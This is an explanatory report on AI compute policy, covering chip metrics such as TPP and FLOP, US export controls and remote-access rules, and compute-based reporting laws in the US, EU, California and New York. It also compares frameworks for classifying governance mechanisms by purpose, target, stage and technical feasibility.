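# Visibility, Allocation and Enforcement: What Governments Use AI Compute Policy For

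## What is AI compute, and how is it counted?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the hardware that supplies it. It is one of three technical inputs to modern AI, alongside the data a system learns from and the algorithms that process it. According to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. By February 2024, when Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, governments had invested in domestic chip production, restricted chip sales to competing countries and subsidised access to compute for users outside the big technology companies. Rules of this kind often depend on a number,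 such as the speed of a chip or the size of a training run, and the units are easy to confuse.

### Chips, clusters and rented computing

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor built for AI work. The most familiar kind descends from the graphics processing unit (GPU), an image-rendering chip that researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012. One example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia announced in 2022. Its main version has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. Most of its speed at AI work comes from specialised circuits that multiply and add large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network.

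Training a large model on a single chip would take too long, so developers use a cluster, which is many AI chips networked to work on one job. The network matters nearly as much as the chips, because each chip must keep exchanging intermediate results with the others. Nvidia's own link between H100s carries 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the standard connection inside a server.

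The same chips can count as one cluster or several, depending on the definition. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even when the parts are far apart, though they note that operators usually keep the chips together to avoid communication delays. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, the rules that require a government licence before listed goods go to certain places, users or uses. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) used the related term "supercomputer" more narrowly, for thousands of processing cores in one location on a fast network, and expressly excluded computers joined over long distances through the internet. Three years later BIS wrote a rule that adds up computing power across "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues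 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), explains these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

Many developers own no cluster and instead rent computing power from a company called a compute provider, usually as a cloud service. The customer sends its work over a network, the provider's chips do the computation, and the results come back. Lawyers call this remote access. Export controls do not fit this arrangement neatly because they developed around goods that cross borders, while rented chips stay where they are. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations.

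Customers use the chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing a vast amount of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, and developers often follow the main run with smaller rounds of adjustment. A single act of inference takes very little compute by comparison, but a company may run many copies of a model for millions of users, so the total can be large. The H100 can do both, so a delivery note for a thousand of them doesn't show which use the buyer plans. The calculations used in a training run can be added up once it ends, while inference continues for as long as the model has customers.

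### From the chip designer to the AI developer

Nvidia designs the H100, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates it on a process customised for Nvidia (Nvidia, 2022). Fabricators depend on very few equipment suppliers, especially for the lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Sastry and colleagues identify chip design, lithography and fabrication as the steps concentrated in a small number of firms, and Heim and colleagues add that it is "often just one". After fabrication, either the fabricator or a specialist packaging company assembles and tests the finished part.

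A server maker then mounts the chips in a machine with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. An H100 server typically holds four or eight chips. Nvidia sells an eight-chip server under its own name and also certifies partner companies' servers. Some servers go directly to the organisation that will run them, while others pass through a reseller, possibly in another country. Each resale is another opportunity for diversion, the movement of chips to an unauthorised user or country.

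The data-centre operator comes next and supplies the building, electricity and cooling. The compute provider sells time on the machines, and the AI developer at the end of the chain uses that time to train or run models. One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, operates data centres, rents out capacity and trains its own models. A start-up, by contrast, may rent from a provider that leases space in somebody else's building and bought its servers from a reseller.

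A government writing a rule has to decide which of these companies must obey it, and an export rule can cover more than exporters. According to National Law Review (2026), the November 2026 BIS rule places duties on fabricators, packagers and exporters, and also on data centres abroad whose use of the chips changes years after delivery.

### Operations, and operations per second

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are enormous, so people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do in a second. The two measures are as different as distance and speed, but people often confuse them, partly because the industry abbreviates the quantity as FLOP or FLOPs and the rate as FLOPS.

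Heim and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. They say models like OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as many. A training run of 10²⁵ operations is therefore roughly in the class of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and a run of 10²⁶ is ten times larger.

Manufacturers list a chip's computing rate on its data sheet, but the figure needs careful reading. For the main version of the H100, Nvidia lists 1,979 teraFLOPS, or trillion operations per second, on 16-bit numbers (numbers that the chip stores using 16 binary digits each). The figure is marked with an asterisk. The matching footnote appears in Nvidia (2024), an earlier edition of the sheet with rounded figures, and states that the rates assume "sparsity" and are half as large without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that the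 developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary "dense" arithmetic doesn't use this shortcut, so the H100's dense rate is 989.5 trillion operations per second, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴.

US export controls fold speed and bit length into a single figure, total processing performance (TPP). To get it, multiply the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. The US definition takes the dense rate, so for the H100:

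989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable. The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion dense operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 again gives 15,832. TPP does vary between versions of the chip. The H100 that plugs into a standard expansion slot is slower, with a starred 16-bit rate of 1,513 on Nvidia's later data sheet, and its TPP is about 12,100.

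TPP leaves out memory and networking, both of which affect what a chip is good for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the treatment of certain chip exports to China, therefore requires each chip to have a TPP below 21,000 and also limits how fast data can move in and out of its memory.

Regulators can also add up the TPP of many chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. (Anyone who opens the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) will find "SI", for "Super Intelligence", wherever older rules had "AI"; an executive order changed the vocabulary.) In H100s the figure works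 out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is about 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the news site TechCrunch put the figure at about 750 H100s or H200s, which is the same result with a little rounding. Using the starred figure from the data sheet would give 379 chips, making the limit seem half as high as it is.

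To calculate how much computation 760 chips could do, we need their peak speed, how long they run, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's data sheets give only peak rates, so the 40% utilisation in the table below is an assumption, though a plausible one.

| Cluster | Total TPP | Operations per second at 40% utilisation | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
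|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.58 billion | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3 days | 29 days |

The results move with the assumption, but not enough to change the picture. At 30% utilisation the smaller cluster needs about 17 months for 10²⁵ operations, and at 50% about ten. A developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the times, since the chip then does twice as many operations a second. (TPP corrects for this and a plain count of operations does not, which is one reason why the two measures can disagree about the same run.)

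A customer at the 12 million TPP limit could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in a year, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would be impractical. The customer could still adapt existing models or run finished ones for many users. Bureau of Industry and Security officials cite both the training and the running of advanced models as reasons for the limit.

### What a compute threshold is

Both the 12 million TPP and a figure such as 10²⁶ operations can serve as a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty begins, such as reporting a training run or applying for a licence. A threshold in TPP applies to capacity, so an official can in principle check it against a list of purchases before anyone switches the machines on. A threshold in training operations applies to what a developer did with the machines, so the official needs to know how long they ran, how heavily they were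 used, and for what. Converting one figure into the other requires the same information.

A compute threshold is also only a proxy for the abilities that worry governments. AlphaFold 2 was better than any human at its task with less than a hundredth of the compute of the best-known language models, and a small specialised model with dangerous abilities would fall below most limits. The link between compute and ability also weakens over time, because better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. Heim and colleagues, who use 10²⁶ operations as their example of a training threshold, warn that such numbers can go out of date fairly quickly and want governments to review them on a schedule.

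### Why governments reach for the hardware

Sastry and colleagues name four properties of AI chips that help governments track or restrict compute: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply-chain concentration. Chips are hard to hide in bulk because they use so much power; 100,000 H100s draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the server. A chip can be in only one place and its owner can refuse to sell it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models can be copied and given away without the holder losing them. Officials can count chips and have a laboratory test their speed, but no comparable unit exists for the worth of an algorithm. Few companies can design or fabricate advanced chips, so a government that wants to follow or restrict the supply has only a few companies to deal with. These properties hold best for very large clusters. As the compute needed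 for a given ability falls, more of the work can move to installations that nobody would notice.

The same paper bases three functions of compute policy on these properties. Visibility is a government's ability to know who develops and uses advanced AI, where, and at what scale. Allocation means changing who gets compute, or for what use, to steer AI development. Enforcement means preventing or responding to violations of AI rules.

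## What are the three functions, and how else can compute policies be sorted?

Sastry and colleagues describe visibility, allocation and enforcement as governance capacities, by analogy with state capacity, political scientists' term for a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Capacities differ from goals, such as public safety, and from policies, such as requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. That requirement increases a government's visibility, which officials can use to anticipate problems, check whether companies obey the law or negotiate with other countries.

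People and organizations outside government also have these capacities. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for anyone with the authority to change rules or norms, including decision-makers at AI companies and bodies that write technical standards. A cloud company that suspends a customer for breaking its terms of service is carrying out enforcement in this sense, even if no government is involved.

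Compute gives regulators more visibility into AI development than into AI use, because a single user can run a finished model on far less hardware than it takes to train one. Enforcement is the hardest of the three capacities to define, because the paper contains three definitions of it.

Sastry and colleagues illustrate each capacity with four mechanisms, twelve in total. The nineteen co-authors differ widely on which of these, if any, would be desirable.

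| Visibility | Allocation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of AI capabilities from public information about compute | Extra compute for beneficial AI | Caps on networking between chips |
| Required reports on large training runs from cloud providers and developers | Redistribution of access across and within countries | Remote enforcement through the chip's hardware |
| An international registry of AI chips | Changes to the overall pace of AI progress | Shared control over the start of risky training runs |
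| Workload monitoring that protects privacy | A joint international AI project | Digital enforcement of norms |

The enforcement column lists only what control over hardware could add to regulators' existing powers, so it omits the civil and criminal penalties that the paper also discusses. A networking cap would let an approved group of chips communicate at full speed but slow their links to any others, so that the owner couldn't assemble a large cluster. Under remote enforcement, a chip would slow down or stop if the regulator didn't renew its digital licence. Shared control would require several parties to approve a big training run cryptographically before it could start. Sastry and colleagues call this kind of enforcement "highly speculative". By contrast, governments already fund compute for researchers and restrict chip sales abroad, both of which belong in the allocation column.

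### Where the categories came from

Sastry and colleagues knew of no standard way to classify compute policies, and they arrived at the three functions by trial and error while organising a set of proposals. They credit Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures, as an influence on visibility and enforcement. They credit the idea of allocation to differential technological development, the principle that societies should develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

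The three functions fit together awkwardly, partly because they come from different sources. In Ostrom's work, monitoring and penalties go together because both support a set of agreed rules. Differential technological development is about which technologies arrive first, and a government can pursue it even when no one has broken a rule.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A government that withholds chips from a company for breaking a safety rule is using allocation to enforce that rule. Their main definition of allocation covers how AI capabilities are distributed among actors and projects, but one of its four mechanisms is to change the pace of the whole field. A cap on annual AI chip production would do that, but they concede that it wouldn't help a government choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. A shorter definition in the paper's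 summary, influence over which systems are built, "when, and by whom", fits better because it includes timing.

### What counts as enforcement

The same summary defines enforcement as the ability to ensure compliance with AI regulations and standards. The opening of the main discussion narrows this to responding to violations of norms or laws. The later part on enforcement begins by defining it as a regulator's capacity "to prevent or respond to violations of rules".

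The choice of definition affects which policies count as enforcement. A definition limited to responses would exclude two of the paper's own four examples, networking caps and shared control over training runs, because both work by prevention. A networking cap, for instance, stops a forbidden training run before it begins. Defining enforcement as "ensuring compliance" would be too broad, because reporting duties and audits also help to ensure compliance, so most of visibility would fall under enforcement.

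The definitions also differ on who can enforce and what they can enforce. A cloud company that drops a customer for reckless but lawful work is enforcing a norm, which counts as enforcement under the definition that mentions norms but not under one that covers only regulators enforcing rules.

Someone comparing two countries would reach different conclusions under each definition. Suppose one country fines ten developers a year for unlicensed training runs, and another has none to fine because its cloud companies refuse unlicensed jobs. Counting responses makes the first country look stronger, although the second has fewer violations. "Prevent or respond" is the most workable of the three definitions because it covers both countries while limiting the category to cases where somebody has broken or might break a rule.

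### Sorting by target, stage or provider

Compute policies can also be sorted by what they act on: a chip, a facility, a workload (the job the chips are running), a model, or an actor such as a company. For example, a networking cap acts on chips, while an identity check acts on a customer. The target largely determines how much harmless activity a rule will restrict. Sastry and colleagues point out that export controls have to focus on who gets the chips rather than what the chips are doing, and can therefore also block useful scientific research. A rule aimed at particular workloads could spare that research, but officials would need a reliable way to tell workloads apart.

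Policies can also be sorted by stage, from the fabrication of a chip through its sale and installation to the training and deployment of a model. This shows how long a government can wait before acting. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone would come too late for the most severe risks. Someone can steal or share a finished model, and regulators would struggle to find every copy.

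Rules on training alone have a different weakness. A developer can often get better results from a finished model by spending more compute each time it runs, for example by having it reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, looked for any treatment of this in three regimes that use training thresholds: the European Union's AI Act, the revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice. None of them attached a duty to inference. Sorting by purpose would hide this gap, since a report on training and a report on inference both count as visibility. (The US limit on remote access, being a limit on capacity, avoids the problem.)

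Ansari also compared twenty measures for the inference stage with twenty hardware-level ones. Nine did the same job as a hardware-level measure at a different stage, so a government can choose when to step in. For example, cloud billing records show how much compute a customer used for training, and counts of the text a model processes give similar information for each request. Another three depended on hardware-level measures. A rule that keeps inference inside one country, for instance, depends on accurate information about where the chips are. The remaining eight had no close hardware-level equivalent, mostly because they deal with things that exist only once a model is in use, such as its answers or the software tools it operates.

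Policies can also be sorted by the role they give a compute provider: securer, record-keeper, verifier or enforcer. This works for cloud rules but not for policies that bypass providers, such as a limit on chip production.

### Sorting by feasibility

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, tried to separate policies that governments could adopt now from those that depend on hardware nobody has built, which none of the schemes above does. The paper dates from April, five months before the inference paper. Ansari reviewed the compute-governance literature from 2022 to 2026 and engineering research on secure hardware. Merging overlapping proposals left twenty mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement.

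Monitoring means finding out what people use compute for, and verification means confirming that a claim about it is true. The 2024 framework puts both under visibility, but there is a good case for separating them. A developer can tell a regulator that a training run took 10²⁵ operations, but the regulator needs an inspection or some other check to know whether the figure is right.

Ansari graded each mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how mature an invention is. The inference paper uses the same four labels and describes its scale as identical to Ansari's, but the definitions differ.

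| Grade | Hardware paper, April 2026 | Inference paper, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A functional prototype or production system exists | A major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, over roughly two to three years |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Key components are missing, for roughly five to ten years |
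| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to implementation | An academic concept that nobody has put into production |

The hardware paper classifies export controls and the use of cloud billing records as currently deployable, counters inside chips that add up operations as requiring research and development, and shared cryptographic control over training runs as speculative. Some mechanisms get two grades because they come in different versions. For example, locating a chip by timing how long its signals take to reach known servers is near-term as software, but a version built into tamper-resistant hardware needs more research.

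The grades distinguish mechanisms that a purpose-based scheme groups together. Suspending a cloud account and disabling a chip with a built-in off-switch are both enforcement, but cloud companies routinely suspend accounts, while the off-switch exists only as a design. Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would suit different settings, and found that those most needed to verify an international treaty were mostly the least mature. This finding is useful for anyone planning a treaty, but it rests on one person's reading of published work, and no panel of experts checked the hardware grades. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

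For the inference paper, Ansari started from products on sale, using public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon captured in May 2026. He examined Amazon's in less detail. Ansari dropped candidates that lacked enough support in research papers or products. Of the twenty that remained, fifteen were currently deployable, two were near-term, two needed research and one was speculative.

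A second rater independently graded seven of the twenty, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. The weighted kappa is 0.74 and the unweighted kappa is 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Seven cases are too few to settle much, and Ansari warns against reading much into the result.

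The figure of fifteen out of twenty also overstates how ready the mechanisms are, because a mechanism earns the top grade if companies already sell the technology behind it, even if that technology isn't good enough for a regulator. Ansari therefore judged each mechanism again against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the developer of a model, the organisation running it, its user, and someone who modifies it. None of the twenty was adequate against a state-level organisation running its own systems, and seventeen were plainly inadequate. All four companies offer output filters, which block harmful answers, but these filters fail against a moderately capable adversary who retrains the model to get round them.

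Customer identification shows why the grades in the two papers can't be compared directly. The hardware paper rates KYC duties as near-term. A single provider can check identities easily enough, but a customer it turns away can split the work among several others, and preventing that takes coordination. The inference paper rates "authenticated account identity" as currently deployable because cloud companies already know who holds each account, though it notes that this falls short of full regulatory KYC. The higher grade reflects a less demanding task, so it isn't evidence of progress between April and September.

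### Three policies under every scheme

The table sorts an export licence, a KYC duty and a subsidised supercomputer, which are a fair test of the categories because they are familiar and have little in common. The entries for target, stage and provider's role are based on how each policy works.

| Way of sorting | Export licence for AI chips | KYC duty on a compute provider | Subsidised supercomputer |
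|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Sastry and colleagues) | Allocation, partly enforcement | Visibility | Allocation |
| Function (Ansari) | Enforcement | Monitoring | No category |
| Target | Chip and recipient | Customer | Facility and its users |
| Stage | Sale, before installation | Before the customer trains or runs a model | Construction, then use |
| Provider's role | None, unless it is buying the chips | Record-keeper | Supplier, which is not one of the four roles |
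| Feasibility (Ansari, hardware paper) | Currently deployable | Near-term | Not graded |

The KYC duty is the easiest to classify. It directly produces information about customers, and every scheme that sorts policies by function classifies it on that basis. It takes on a second function only if someone uses the information to refuse service.

Export licences are harder to place. Sastry and colleagues class export controls as "negative redistribution", a form of allocation that makes it harder for particular countries to get compute, but add in a footnote that they are arguably also enforcement, at least in part. Ansari classes them as enforcement without qualification. The disagreement is easier to settle case by case, by asking which rule, if any, the refusal of a licence upholds. If a government refuses chips to a company that skipped a compulsory safety test because it skipped the test,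 the refusal is a penalty and therefore enforcement. If the government refuses because the company's home country is a strategic rival, the refusal is allocation, since nobody has broken a rule on AI. A fine for smuggling the chips is enforcement in either case, because smuggling breaks export law.

The supercomputer has no place in Ansari's scheme. Monitoring, verification and enforcement are all ways of checking or constraining what people do, and a subsidy does neither. Sastry and colleagues treat this kind of public computing as a standard example of allocation, and cite the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to compute. An analyst who used only Ansari's three headings would miss everything that governments spend on compute for researchers, start-ups and public projects, which is the strongest reason to keep allocation as a separate function.

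### When purpose and effect differ

Sorting policies by purpose also helps a government see its alternatives. If officials want to know who holds large amounts of compute, they could use a chip registry or a reporting duty for data centres. A list sorted by target would put these options in separate categories, because one applies to chips and the other to facilities.

Sorting policies by purpose captures what officials intended but misses effects that nobody intended or announced. Sastry and colleagues think that government support for chip manufacturing has probably already sped up AI progress by helping companies cut costs and expand production. If those governments wanted jobs or secure supplies, the subsidies would be classed as industrial policy, even though they also changed the pace of AI, which is one of the four allocation mechanisms.

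Compute policies can also undermine their own purpose. Export controls give the target country a stronger incentive to develop its own chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls that are too strict backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while controls that are too lenient let evasion continue. The model shows that this could happen but isn't evidence that it has. Subsidised compute carries a similar risk. Sastry and colleagues expect most academic and non-profit users to put it to good use, but warn that without oversight some of it could support unjustifiably dangerous research.

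Other side effects are useful to the government. An application for an export licence names the goods, the buyer and the intended use, so officials learn something about demand for chips even when they approve every request. The operator of a public supercomputer knows how much computing time each project has used, even without a reporting law. The purpose of export licensing and public supercomputers is allocation, but they also add to visibility.

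So a policy shouldn't have to fit a single category. The 2024 framework lets one measure add to several capacities at once, but a one-word label such as "allocation" hides this. A fuller description would give the stated reason for a policy separately from each capacity it has changed in practice. The two also need different evidence. A regulation's text and officials' statements can establish why a government introduced a KYC duty, but finding out whether the duty improved visibility requires checking the records that providers collected and whether any official used them.

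## What can a government learn about AI from data on compute?

A government can learn from data on compute who has enough hardware to train an advanced model, where that hardware is and roughly how long a training run would take. It can learn much less about what the finished model can do. The four relevant kinds of data are public estimates of clusters, companies' reports of training runs and clusters, records of chip ownership, and evidence about the workloads on the chips. Each is more detailed than the one before and generally harder to get.

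### Public estimates of clusters

Analysts estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, building permits, power contracts and company announcements. Some of the most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. BIS cited an Epoch page by Robi Rahman, David Owen and Josh You in a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), when it judged that "all or virtually all models in use" had needed fewer operations than a threshold of 10²⁶.

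Suppose permits suggest that a site draws 100 megawatts and the owner has announced that it is full of H100s. If each chip accounts for 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatts, including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, the site holds between about 62,000 and 83,000 chips. At 30% to 50% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take between four and nine weeks.

That range is narrow enough to show whether the owner could train a model of that size at all, which is the main question. The estimate also gives some warning, because a site of this size takes many months to build. But it depends on knowing which chips are inside, since newer ones do more operations per watt. A photograph of the roof also does not show who rents the machines, or whether they are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

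Missing sites are a bigger problem than errors in the data on known ones. In 2025, Epoch compiled a data set of about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that they held only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance. A government that relied on such a list could learn a good deal, but mostly about the clusters that companies advertise.

Analysts can also estimate the compute behind a particular model. If they know its size and how much text it learned from, they can use a standard approximation:

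operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula counts only those in use. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the 10²⁶ threshold. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware and the length of the run. Companies that keep their models' weights private now rarely publish the inputs to either calculation. Their frontier models of 2026 have no public training-compute estimates, so outsiders may know more about these companies' data centers than about the models trained there.

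### Reports of training runs and clusters

With a reporting law, a government can require a company to provide information that the company already has. The United States, the European Union, California and New York have all used training compute to decide who has to report, but they differ in what companies must report.

| Measure | What triggers the duty | What the company supplies | Timing | Status |
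|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; a cluster in one data centre with a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second | Training plans, security measures, ownership of model weights and safety-test results; location and total power of clusters | Ongoing | Revoked January 2025 |
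| US proposed rule (September 2024) | Training above 10²⁶ operations; a cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations a second and networking above 300 gigabits a second | Notice of current and planned activity, then answers to BIS's questions | Quarterly, with 30 days to answer questions | Not finalised |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations in total | Notice that the model meets the condition, with supporting information | Within two weeks | Applies since August 2025 |
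| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A public report on each new model; from large developers, a safety framework and risk assessments | Model report by release; serious incidents normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations by a developer with revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

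The two American federal measures came closest to a general census of large-scale AI development. Section 4.2 of the executive order (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies developing powerful general-purpose models and anyone who acquired or possessed a large cluster. Its numerical thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. It also called for rules requiring US cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

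BIS's proposal would have made this routine. By 15 April, for instance, a company would have had to report any qualifying activity it planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions about training plans, security, who possessed the weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. After its last qualifying activity, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

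The six-month horizon is the most useful part of this design, because a public estimate can show that a cluster exists, but only the company knows when it plans to start a large training run. The four topics BIS had to ask about omitted the location and total computing power of each cluster, although the executive order had demanded both. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have added those questions.

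The cluster threshold also depended on how operations were counted. The proposed text did not specify a number format, so reaching 10²⁰ operations a second could take about 101,000 H100s at the chip's dense 16-bit speed or 50,500 at its 8-bit speed. The text did exclude sparsity, which the executive order had not addressed, and it no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre.

At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a sixth of the threshold capacity could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six months without being reportable as a cluster. The government would then have depended on the developer to report the run. The rule applied only to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the country, so it would not have covered a foreign company training abroad.

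### What happened to the American reports

BIS began collecting information before it had a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024 it sent a compulsory pilot survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of this kind. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* confirms that major developers and compute providers sent initial responses. BIS's announcement of the proposed rule that September, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), mentioned the survey but gave no results.

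BIS has a legal reason for not publishing the survey answers. It carried out the survey under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about the industries behind national defence. The Act forbids officials to publish confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Officials may have learned a great deal from the survey, but nobody outside government can check.

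In the proposed rule, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It didn't say whether the estimate came from the survey. A range that starts at zero seems strangely wide given that BIS had already questioned the leading companies, though it may have chosen the range to avoid revealing anyone's answers. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or about 330 hours each if there were fifteen.

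The rule was still a proposal when AGORA collected its copy, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in mid-November. President Trump then rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. BIS's survey powers under that law came through an older order, so a future administration could ask similar questions again.

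### The European and state laws

The EU's notification duty starts at a tenth of the American threshold. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so if the two weeks ran only from reaching the threshold, training could be over before the notice was due.

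The provider can use its notification to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a model that nobody reported. The presumption can therefore be corrected in either direction, which makes it more flexible than a fixed cut-off. But the Commission first has to learn about the unreported model, and public estimates are one possible source.

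The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification among the duties that have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce these duties a year later and sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

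The EU uses the amount of compute to identify models that deserve attention, and officials then ask about other things. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would give the public some of the information that the American survey kept secret. The list would name models, so a regulator that wanted a map of clusters would need another source.

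SB 53 and the RAISE Act use compute in much the same way. Under SB 53, a developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, including models the public has never seen. Neither law requires developers to disclose how many operations a training run took or where the chips were. A published report implies only that the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, which could mean slightly more or ten times as much.

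All these reports depend on companies' own figures, and a company may have reasons to understate them. The two remaining kinds of data would let a regulator check those figures.

### Records of chip ownership

A complete chip register would record each chip's identity, owner and location, and owners would update it after every sale or move. Officials could add up each company's chips and see which companies had enough for a frontier training run, including those that had never reported one. They could also compare the register with the fabricators' total output, which is much easier to establish than the location of every chip after several resales.

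The international registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss would work along these lines. Existing records are narrower, and some are by-products of export control. BIS's Validated End-User programme lets approved foreign buyers receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In 2024 BIS extended it to data centres in certain countries. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024) explains that applicants had to describe their customers, their security plans and any links to organisations on US restricted lists. Approved data centres had to report twice a year and could not re-export the chips without further permission.

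Records like these connect chips to a building, an operator and a group of customers, which a satellite image can't do. But they cover only data centres that applied to this programme, and none in the United States, where a buyer needs no export licence.

Even a nearly complete register could miss something important. If the world had the equivalent of five million H100s and a register accounted for 99% of them, 50,000 would be missing. An organisation that had those chips in a single cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months at 40% utilisation. The missing chips would matter much less if they were broken, scrapped or scattered among hundreds of small buyers. The register would show the same gap in both cases, so officials would need inspections or other intelligence to find out which was true.

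Data on who owns chips also doesn't show who uses them. A cloud company may own 100,000 chips and train no models itself, while its largest customer rents them to train a frontier model. To identify that customer, a government needs the cloud company's records, including any that KYC rules require it to keep.

### Evidence about workloads

The most detailed data shows what the chips did. A regulator could use it to verify a developer's report or check that a cluster ran only the jobs its operator declared. Much of the research on this concerns a hypothetical international agreement whose members don't trust one another.

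Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, build on an agenda that Baker and colleagues set out in 2025, which separates four tasks:

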